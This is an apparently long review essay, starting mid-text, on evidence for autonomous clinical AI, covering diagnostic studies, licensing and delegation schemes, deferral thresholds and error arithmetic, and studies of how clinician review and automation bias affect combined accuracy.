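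The records also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so this study and the one in *Science* both depend on patients from one Boston hospital. Ferber and colleagues could not rule out that some of the records were in the underlying models' training data, and they suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound. The cardiologist and AI researcher Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, calls the improvement in diagnosis clear but notes that the study involved only four board-certified physicians and eight conditions.

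MIRA's accuracy is also well below Emanuel's 99.9%. At 87.8%, it makes about 122 errors in 1,000 cases, so a physician who overrides it ten times could be right every time. How often she is right depends on how well she can spot its errors. Ferber and colleagues write that medical AI agents should not currently be designed to replace health professionals, and they expect hospitals to begin with narrow tasks under explicit physician review.

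### AMIE and treatment over several visits

The other *Nature* paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer version of AMIE on treatment and follow-up. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians worked through the same 100 scenarios, with actors playing the patients over three text-chat visits per scenario. Three specialists rated each treatment plan without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written it.

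The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The gap was wider for precision, with 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations after the first visit rated precise enough, compared with 62% of the physicians'. A physician who typed "start an antibiotic" would score lower than a system that named the drug, dose and duration. In a real clinic, the ordering software would make her enter those details, which might narrow the gap.

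Following guidelines counted heavily in the ratings, and this probably favoured AMIE, which searches guidelines as it works. The physicians could consult the guidelines too, but the guidelines were British and the physicians practised in Canada and India. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. If some of those departures are good medicine, as Parsons and Rodman believe, a score for following guidelines could penalise experienced clinicians for good decisions.

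AMIE had a smaller lead and a lower score on a separate test of drug knowledge. On the harder questions, with access to reference material, it answered 57.9% correctly and the physicians 47.8%. The researchers chose questions that an AI model could not answer unaided, so both scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday prescribing. Still, outscoring physicians does not make a system safe to prescribe alone if both get a large share of the answers wrong.

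Liévin and colleagues formally concluded that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the physicians', meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin, although AMIE scored significantly higher on several measures. They state that AMIE is not ready for clinical care. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual consultations.

### Better scores and better care

Topol wrote on X, in response to the JAMA essay, that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" (quoted in Southwick). The Boston study did use real records, but no patient received treatment based on the model's answers. Emanuel also says that only a few studies have taken place in real clinical situations and that AI needs testing there.

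Even if the same results came from real clinics, they would not show that patients did better, because the five cognitive tasks are processes rather than outcomes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, draws on decades of attempts to improve the quality of health care. Hospitals often measured processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and assumed that patients would then do better, but in some cases the evidence for that link was weak. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome.

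The Kenyan system advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so the trial does not directly test AI alone. Those who agree with Emanuel could even blame the clinicians for the disappointing result. But the trial does show how an apparent improvement in care can fail to improve a patient's health, because the patient may not be able to afford the drug or may have got better anyway. The essay cites one randomised trial in patients with a more favourable result. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. But this result measures how quickly patients reached a dose, and their health over the following years might matter more.

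Other evidence complicates the claim that AI is ahead at all five tasks. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found that they were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis, the second task on the essay's list. This does not refute the essay, because the models could still beat physicians at their weakest task. But a model can score well on the final diagnosis despite giving a poor list of alternatives at the start, when the physician has to decide what to rule out.

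Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates replies that newer models have also replaced the ones behind the favourable results. But a model's age is a stronger objection to unfavourable results, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed. If an older model succeeded in a fair test, its successor would probably succeed too. Using a better model doesn't make an unfair test fair, however. A newer version of MIRA might score 95% on the same 574 cases, but that score wouldn't show how well it would do with the patients whom the researchers had filtered out.

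Topol wants research in real clinics, but Emanuel told Southwick that unsettled regulation, liability and payment tend to inhibit such trials. A hospital that let MIRA treat pneumonia without a physician would need a regulator's permission and an agreement about who is liable for MIRA's mistakes. The hospital might also earn nothing for the treatment, because payment systems have no category for care without a clinician.

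This explains why the evidence is missing but does not replace it. The obstacles also do not block every useful trial. A hospital could have AI record a decision for each arriving patient while physicians treated the patients as usual, without seeing the AI's decisions. Researchers could then compare those decisions with what happened to the patients, including those with confusing cases. This would test the second premise without letting AI act alone. It could not show what happens when the AI's own choices change the course of an illness, which is where the complaint about the rules is strongest.

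### A licence for the machine

If no clinician approves individual decisions, someone else has to decide when a system is good enough and notice when it no longer is. Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed an answer in JAMA in May 2026. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that they want AI to be licensed in a similar way to doctors, because a technology that adapts and takes risky clinical decisions needs "a fundamentally different regulatory framework". Wachter supports this even though he thinks physicians with AI will outperform AI alone, which suggests that people can agree on who should permit autonomous systems while disagreeing about whether they are the best option.

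A device regulator typically judges a product for a stated use, on evidence the manufacturer submits. Licensing is an assessment of a practitioner that continues throughout their career. A new doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, receives a licence and must keep it up to date, and a medical board can restrict or revoke it. Licensing a system like MIRA might involve an examination on unseen cases, a period in which physicians approved its orders, permission to treat certain conditions alone, and regular reports on how its patients fared. According to Axios, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper in August 2026 that considered assessing devices based on generative AI much as examiners assess physicians.

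The supervised period could provide some of the real-world evidence that the JAMA essay lacks. The hospital would have to record what the AI proposed before any physician changes, or nobody could tell whether the results came from the AI's decisions or the physicians'.

The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a company can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor who passed her examinations last year is still much the same doctor. The licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new examination. Software also can't be deterred by the threat of losing its livelihood, so any penalty would have to fall on the company that sells it or the hospital that uses it.

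Suspending an AI system's licence is harder still. When a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually absorb her patients. If a regulator suspended a system that managed diabetes for 200,000 people (an invented figure), they would all need other care that same day. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, and patients would need the same doctors if a system were suspended. But he also warns that physicians lose their skills when they rely on AI, so a licensing body would have to make sure that enough doctors kept up those skills before it could safely suspend a system.

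## The case for autonomy limited to set tasks and cases

A licence that lets software treat only certain conditions on its own is already a form of limited autonomy. Supporters of limited autonomy often want to divide the work further, so that among patients with the same condition, the software decides the cases it handles reliably and a clinician decides the rest. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people and machines often make different mistakes. An image blemish that a pathologist would ignore can mislead an AI model, but the model may also find signs of cancer too small for the pathologist to see. If their mistakes differ, a hospital could make fewer errors by sending each case to whichever is more reliable on it.

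Jia and colleagues think hospitals waste this advantage when AI only advises and a clinician decides every case. The clinician still has to spend time on each case, and seeing the AI's answer may anchor them to a wrong diagnosis.

### Five levels of authority, set task by task

In November 2026 the Journal of Medical Internet Research published a scheme for dividing control by task. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) assigns a level from A0 to A4 to each combination of a task and an action, as a particular hospital uses it, so one product can have several levels. Insulin software, for example, might be at A3 for small dose adjustments and A1 for starting a new drug. The insulin examples in the table are invented.

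| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's glucose readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends 3 units, and a doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order, and the pump delivers 3 units once a doctor confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The pump adjusts doses by itself within limits the hospital has set |
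| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the patient's diabetes for months and revises its own plan |

The "action-enablement boundary" lies between A1 and A2. At A1 a doctor has to turn the advice into an order, but at A2 the order is ready and needs only her confirmation. Liu and Liu require that confirmation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The doctor decides at both levels, but it is easier to accept a mistake with a single click than when she has to enter the drug and dose herself.

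The "delegation boundary" lies between A2 and A3. From A3 up, the system may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Supervision is a separate matter, so an A3 pump could have a nurse on the loop or nobody watching it.

Utah may soon write a similar boundary into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state published in November for its 2027 legislative session. An "assistive" system could take no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision, while a "directive" system could act before a provider's review if it followed an approved written protocol. A separate class would cover systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before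 the output reaches the patient, so releasing 50 orders with one click would presumably not qualify.

Liu and Liu propose that each hospital record what a system may do, and under what conditions, in an "automation scope of practice". The term comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. The hospital would also keep an "autonomy safety case", which links each permission to evidence from that hospital's own use and to the risks that remain. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes a narrow scope in a Utah pilot, where an AI system for acne chooses from a fixed list of skin treatments and cannot prescribe oral drugs.

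Deciding which tasks to delegate is harder than recording them. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes sorting tasks by their clinical risk, their urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much they depend on a physician's knowledge of the context. It reserves tasks for physicians when a mistake could be irreversible or time is critical. That seems sensible for software that drafts treatment plans, but urgency can also be a reason to delegate, as with the patient whose glucose kept rising for forty minutes while the doctor was busy on another ward.

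### Taking authority away again

The evidence behind a permission can stop applying to a patient overnight. Liu and Liu propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it fail. For the insulin pump, withholding might mean skipping one adjustment because the latest reading is missing. If the patient started taking steroids, which raise glucose, the hospital might downgrade the pump from A3 to A2 so that a doctor had to confirm each dose. If several sensors turned out to be faulty, the hospital might suspend the software on every ward and have nurses give insulin as usual.

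In their paper on long-running agents, which includes the warfarin example, Liu and Liu set out when an agent's authority should narrow. They call this point a reauthorisation boundary, and it has to come early enough for staff to notice the problem, reconstruct what the agent has done and still help the patient. They would judge how much room for correction remains by the patient's physical condition, whether staff can test and treat in time, and how reliable the information is. A good result on one of these should not make up for a dangerous gap in another. For example, the patient on warfarin may feel well, but that would not offset an out-of-date blood test and unanswered calls.

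If the agent lost a permission, a clinician would have to renew it for a stated scope and period, even if the readings had improved. The agent could not change its own permissions or the thresholds that govern them.

*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) adds that competence alone should not determine how much a machine that acts on the body may do. It should also matter whether people could detect a credible failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and whether the harm would stay within bounds. A robot that sews arteries better than any surgeon might still not qualify to act alone if nobody could repair a tear in time.

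This condition may be too strict if a hospital applies it only to the robot. A surgeon can also tear an artery, and that tear is no easier to repair. If the robot tore arteries half as often, more patients would be injured by refusing to let it operate than by allowing it. The condition makes more sense as a reason to redesign the robot so that patients are more likely to survive its failures, which is one of the responses Liu and Liu recommend.

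These are all proposals, and none shows that patients do better. Liu and Liu want independent researchers to check whether different people would assign the same level to the same system and what the scheme would cost hospitals to run.

### How deferral works, and what it does to the error rate

Within a permitted task, the software defers a case to a clinician when its confidence is too low. For each case, it produces an answer and a confidence score, say from 0 to 1. The hospital sets a threshold, such as 0.95, and the software's answer takes effect only if the score is above it.

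Let k be the share of cases the machine keeps, m its error rate on those cases, and d the clinician's error rate on the cases passed to her. Then:

Total error = (k × m) + ((1 − k) × d)

It is easy to use the wrong number for d. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 easy and 200 hard. A clinician reading all of them gets 2% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 16 + 40 = 56 errors, or 5.6%. The machine alone would get 1% of the easy scans and 30% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 8 + 60 = 68 errors.

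Now suppose the machine keeps the 800 easy scans and passes the rest to the clinician. A manager who used the clinician's average error rate for d would expect an overall error rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5.6%, or about 1.9%. But the clinician now reads only the hard scans, and she is wrong on 20% of them. The true rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, or 48 errors.

Deferral still beats both the clinician alone and the machine alone in this example, though by much less than the manager expected. At five minutes a scan, it also cuts the clinician's reading time from about 83 hours to about 17.

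The result depends on her being better than the machine at the hard scans. If she got 35% of them wrong, passing them to her would cause more errors than leaving them with the machine, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict. Raising the confidence threshold can increase errors for the same reason. Suppose the hospital raises it so that the machine also passes her the 200 hardest of the easy scans. If the machine would have made 5 errors on these and she makes 8, the total rises from 48 to 51. To minimise errors, the machine should keep a case whenever it is less likely than the clinician to get it wrong, even if its confidence is fairly low.

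This assumes that every error is equally harmful. Jia and colleagues criticise CoDoc, an earlier deferral system, for relying on confidence alone, because some decisions are serious enough to need a person even when the AI's confidence is high. They propose three routes: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction. The choice would also depend on the patient's history and the known weaknesses of the software and the clinicians.

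Jia and colleagues' main example is COBIx, software that reads biopsies from the large bowel. About 30–40% of these biopsies are normal. The software could report some of the normal ones by itself, while a pathologist would interpret its findings on abnormal ones. The researchers consider image analysis better suited to this limited autonomy than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly and treatment needs constant adjustment.

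### Ruling out prostate cancer

In a rule-out pathway, the only final decision the software can make is that the patient does not have the disease. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prostate MRI pathway as a case study. The software analyses the scan along with relevant clinical information and sorts it into one of three groups. If it confidently finds no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. If it finds no cancer but has low confidence, or if cancer seems likely, a radiologist reviews the scan.

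The software therefore cannot diagnose cancer by itself. A false alarm goes to a radiologist, who may correct it, but nobody routinely looks at a scan that the software has wrongly cleared. The main danger is missed cancers, so the hospital knows which error to look for.

Shojaei and colleagues analysed the legal duties such a system would create but collected no performance data. They cite earlier research in which AI triage of prostate scans reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%, which would mean 125 fewer scans to read out of every 1,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software missed cancer in 2 of those 125 men and a radiologist would have missed it in 1. The hospital would read 125 fewer scans but miss one more cancer, unless its radiologists used the saved time to find cancers they would otherwise have missed in the other 875.

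But a radiologist on this pathway knows before she opens a scan that the software did not clear it. That knowledge might change how she reads it.

### An experiment on what clinicians do after a deferral

Most evaluations of deferral have not accounted for this possibility. Researchers typically collect clinicians' and AI decisions separately, then calculate how a combination would have scored. They assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as she would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. In selective prediction, the system hides outputs that may be harmful and asks the clinician to decide for herself.

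Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients, drawn from 45 real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure, and decided how to treat them. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), alone or in any combination. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three decisions.

The clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each cause. Three of those six came from a group on which the model had made potentially harmful predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to a version that withheld the inaccurate ones and stated that the model "defers to you". The researchers could withhold every wrong prediction because they knew the right diagnoses. To imitate an imperfect system,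 they also withheld a few correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

The table gives the results for the conditions on which the researchers had marked the model's prediction as potentially harmful.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | False positives (treated without need) | False negatives (needed treatment missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
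| All predictions, including wrong ones | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5. The remaining gap, between 55% and 62%, was not statistically significant, but false negatives rose significantly. Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when the model withheld a wrong answer as when it gave one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that leaving acute respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

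Clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia score as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. They may also have paid more attention to the causes that did have scores. Experience or training might help. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, false negatives rose by only 2 points over the level without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and more likely to be physicians.

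The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians might take more care with a real patient. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors. The model also usually withheld only part of its output, so a clinician might see a score for heart failure but none for pneumonia. A radiologist who receives a scan with no AI output could react differently. In an earlier conservation task by Bondi and colleagues, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none, deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

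Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that d stays the same once deferral begins. The clinicians' overall error rate rose from 38% without AI to 45% when the model withheld its wrong answers, an increase of nearly a fifth. The same proportional increase in the invented hospital would raise the clinician's error rate on hard scans from 20% to almost 24%. The total would be about 55 errors, compared with 56 if she read every scan herself, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy would be lost. She would still save 67 hours of reading.

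### Unfamiliar patients

Deferral fails if the system gives a wrong answer a high confidence score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks, which most of these systems use, tend to be overconfident, and that scores may not reflect real conditions. Correct answers do tend to score higher than wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, so the scores carry some information. But a patient unlike anyone in the training data can still get a high score, and then no clinician will look at the case.

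In the invented hospital, deferral leads to fewer errors than the clinician working alone only if the machine gets less than 2% of its 800 scans wrong. If the hospital bought a new scanner and the machine's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, the machine would make 24 errors, which with the other 40 would bring the total to 64.

One remedy is to check whether a case falls within the permitted range before relying on the score. COBIx excludes slides that are out of focus or contain tissue from outside the large bowel. Jia and colleagues would also send cases of a type that the software often gets wrong straight to a clinician. This works only if the hospital can recognise the type beforehand. One prostate cancer tool performed poorly on tumours altered by hormone treatment, which a hospital could identify from patients' records. The tool also performed poorly on a rare form called foamy gland carcinoma,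 but a hospital can't route those cases to a pathologist until someone has recognised them.

The hospital can also have clinicians recheck a random sample of the cases the machine kept, although this may detect a problem slowly. If they rechecked 5% of the 800 scans, or 40, they would expect to find 0.4 errors at the old error rate and 1.2 at the new one, a difference too small to notice. After 25 batches of 800 scans, the difference would be clear, with about 10 errors expected at the old rate and about 30 at the new one. By then, the machine would have made 400 more errors than at the old rate.

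### Pressure to widen the limits

Sceptics can also object that narrow limits will widen over time. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) argues that clinical AI must move towards supervised and full autonomy to deliver its full value, although most products on sale are still assistive or semi-autonomous. Public money may soon support such a change. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) reports that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, envisions rewarding providers who use AI to improve quality and cut costs. The agency would judge AI by a "better than today" standard. Its roadmap is not binding and starts with low-risk uses.

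Wider limits can be justified. Mesko expects permissions to grow as evidence accumulates, and the AMA's framework also allows authority to change with the evidence. The worry is that hospitals will widen the limits to save money. A hospital could do so without asking for new permission, by lowering the confidence threshold. If the machine in the invented hospital also kept 100 of the hard scans, the clinician would save another eight hours. At the earlier error rates, total errors would rise from 48 to 58, which is worse than having her read everything.

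Liu and Liu's scope of practice would help here if it included the threshold, because changing the threshold would then require revising the permission and the evidence for it. They also say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and that a hospital with too few supervisors should delegate less or add staff rather than switch off safety alerts. But the hospital that would enforce these rules also saves money by relaxing them. An outside body, such as the licensing board Emanuel and his colleagues propose, might be better placed to enforce them.

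### Losing practice on the easy cases

Emanuel and colleagues worry that physicians who use AI will lose their skills. Deferral could make this worse by removing the easy cases, which junior doctors usually learn on. A radiologist who rarely sees a normal prostate may also become less sure of what normal looks like, and she would need that skill when the software failed.

Hospitals could respond by returning some easy cases to clinicians at random. If a clinician read 100 of the 800 easy scans along with her 200 hard ones, she would still read far fewer than 1,000, but she would keep more of her practice, and her answers could be used to check the software's. If the returned scans carried no label, she also couldn't assume that every scan in her queue had been too hard for the software, so she might read the deferred ones more as she would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues told their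 participants about every deferral, so their experiment cannot show whether mixing in unlabelled easy scans would have this effect.

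## Does a clinician's review make the machine's result better or worse?

Even a clinician who has kept her skills can make a machine's results worse, because the same power that lets her correct an error lets her replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the machine is right and h the share of its correct outputs that she overturns, while c remains the share of its errors that she corrects. By the earlier condition for an independent check, her review then helps only when:

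(1 − p) × c > p × h

In a hypothetical example, the machine is right in 95% of cases, and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct outputs. The corrections add 2.0 percentage points of accuracy (0.05 × 0.40), and the mistaken overrides remove 2.85 points (0.95 × 0.03). Review therefore lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.15%.

The clinician's review adds more errors than it removes, although her work might impress an observer. She fixes two errors in every five and leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, but the machine produces 19 correct outputs for every error, so she has 19 times as many chances to introduce an error as to fix one. To break even, she would have to overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs or fix 57% of the errors.

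The same clinician would considerably improve the results of a less accurate machine. If the machine were right in only 80% of cases, her review would gain 8 percentage points and lose 2.4, raising accuracy to 85.6%. So a hospital that measured the benefit of review with last year's software can't assume that review still helps after an upgrade.

Only errors that the clinician corrects count towards c. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another therefore doesn't count, but blocking a drug the patient is allergic to does, even if the clinician has no better drug in mind.

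### Weighing errors by harm

In 1,000 cases, the clinician reviewing the 95% accurate machine removes 20 errors and adds 28.5. Suppose the errors she removes are mostly dangerous doses, averaging 3 units of harm each, and the errors she adds are mostly unnecessary blood tests, averaging 1 unit. She then prevents 60 units of harm and causes 28.5, so her review reduces total harm even though it lowers accuracy. This holds whenever the average error she removes does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average error she adds.

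A clinician's review can also raise accuracy but leave patients worse off. With the 80% accurate machine, she removes 80 errors per 1,000 cases and adds 24. If each error she removes is trivial, with a harm of 1, and each error she adds is a missed cancer, with a harm of 5, she prevents 80 units of harm and causes 120.

Most studies of review count every error equally, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) counts a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable at nearby values, so the weights do not measure how much patients suffer. A hospital would have to decide how many needless scans are as bad as one missed cancer, and sensible people would disagree.

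### What the pooled studies found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, in medicine and other fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives their results in standard deviations, which allow comparison between studies that use different scoring scales. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, as expected from the condition above.

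These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the technology they tested is out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The losses also came from decision tasks, while people creating content with AI tended to gain. Diagnosis is a decision task, and writing a discharge letter probably counts as creating content.

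The same group has since automated its analysis so that new studies can be added as they appear. In the October update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of these comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Newer AI has evidently not eliminated this loss. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital's review. The standard is also harsh, because researchers use the scores themselves to identify which did better alone, and chance tends to make the higher of two scores a little too high.

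The clinical evidence looks similar. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone (full complementarity). Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* appears to describe the same analysis, and reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone and that fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than either alone.

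*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for clinicians working with AI. This is compatible with the findings above, because a clinician working with AI can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The comparison with the clinician alone helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but deciding whether a clinician should check its output requires the comparison with the AI alone.

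### Five experiments with physicians

Much of the recent argument goes back to a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who could use it scored 76%, according to epocrates. Physicians without it scored 74%, so access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked whether a better design would change this. They used the same written cases and scoring scheme but instructed GPT-4 to follow a set procedure. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the software then listed their points of agreement and disagreement and critiqued each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 27 clinicians to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to give their own answers first.

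The clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. The others scored 75% before they saw its analysis and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show whether the clinicians' involvement lowered the score by a few points. It does suggest that design matters, because the gap between the AI and the clinicians using it was 16 points in the earlier trial and only 2 to 5 points in this one.

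In *NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues tested treatment plans as well as diagnoses. They based the cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect patients. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than the plans of many AI systems working alone.

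The physicians often left out good advice from the chatbot. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the chatbot's answers. The physicians and the chatbot must therefore have made different errors.

This finding is limited in two ways. The chatbot's score reflects what these physicians got out of it with an average of 1.8 messages per case, and a more careful request might have produced a better plan. The calculation also assumes that the physician adopts every suggestion. She adds her own ideas but never rejects the chatbot's, so she is no longer reviewing its work.

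Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap, in *RareLens*. Their system combines the reasoning of several language models to help with rare diseases, which doctors often miss because they see each one so rarely. They compared it with 23 physicians on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare. To succeed on a rare case, a physician or the system had to be right at every stage, from suspecting a rare disease through diagnosis and treatment to predicting the outcome. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases (about 79 patients), physicians assisted by it in 10.0% (about 37), and unaided physicians in 0.8% (about 3).

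The all-or-nothing criterion enlarges the gap, since one mistake at the start fails the whole case. At the first stage, RareLens flagged 78% of the rare cases, assisted physicians 57% and unaided physicians 37%. The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's output. After seeing it, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers at this stage and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. The advice helped them far more than it harmed them, but they still left about half of their errors uncorrected.

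Nearly three in ten of these patients had a rare disease. The share is far lower in an ordinary clinic, so false alarms would matter more there. In a larger test without physicians, RareLens caught 77.8% of rare cases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 had a rare disease, those rates would produce about 39 correct alarms and 62 false ones, so a clinician who could tell them apart would be valuable.

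*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone and gland cases alone, then again after reading the output of an AI system called PULSE. All five improved, but none reached the system's score.

The scores in the table measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

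| Experiment | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues, every stage right in a rare disease | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis by junior specialists | 35% | 48% to 56% | 57% |

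### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias lowers c. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. The clinicians' diagnoses got worse, and showing them visual explanations of the AI's output did not solve the problem. In another study the paper cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. A hospital that adds software explanations to make review safer may therefore get more agreement without more scrutiny.

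Errors of omission are particularly hard to catch. In *NOHARM*, they made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. Suppose the software proposes four sensible steps for a patient with chest pain but omits the one test that would have shown a torn aorta. A doctor who checks the proposal line by line will find nothing wrong with any of the steps. To notice the missing test, she has to work out the case herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save her.

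Clinicians also reject good advice, which raises h. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one standard measure the AI outperformed 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. Chen and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their experiment, though they did not test the cause. The most valuable suggestions about rare diseases are often surprising, and a physician who has just committed to a common diagnosis has a reason to dismiss them.

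A general warning to trust the machine less would probably raise both c and h. Suppose the reviewer of the 95% machine follows such a warning, and now corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs. She gains 3.0 points and loses 4.75, so accuracy falls to 93.25%, which is worse than before the warning. She needs a way to tell the machine's errors from its correct answers, and changing how much she trusts it overall doesn't give her one.

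Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* describes research in which more accurate tools improved radiologists' performance and poor ones reduced it. This suggests that the radiologists were not good at spotting which outputs to ignore.

### When the clinician's mistakes reach the model

The condition for useful review treats p as fixed, which assumes that the machine produces its answer without input from the clinician. This is often untrue with a chatbot, since a doctor may type in her own suspicions along with the patient's symptoms.

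*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of clinician input in simulations based on 61 published cases. The researchers tested 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed every case alone, then with an expert's notes that listed the right diagnosis, and then with misleading notes that left it out. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis each time.

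Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the notes contained the answer. A 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, cited in *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, also found that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Misleading notes lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and there was no drop for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

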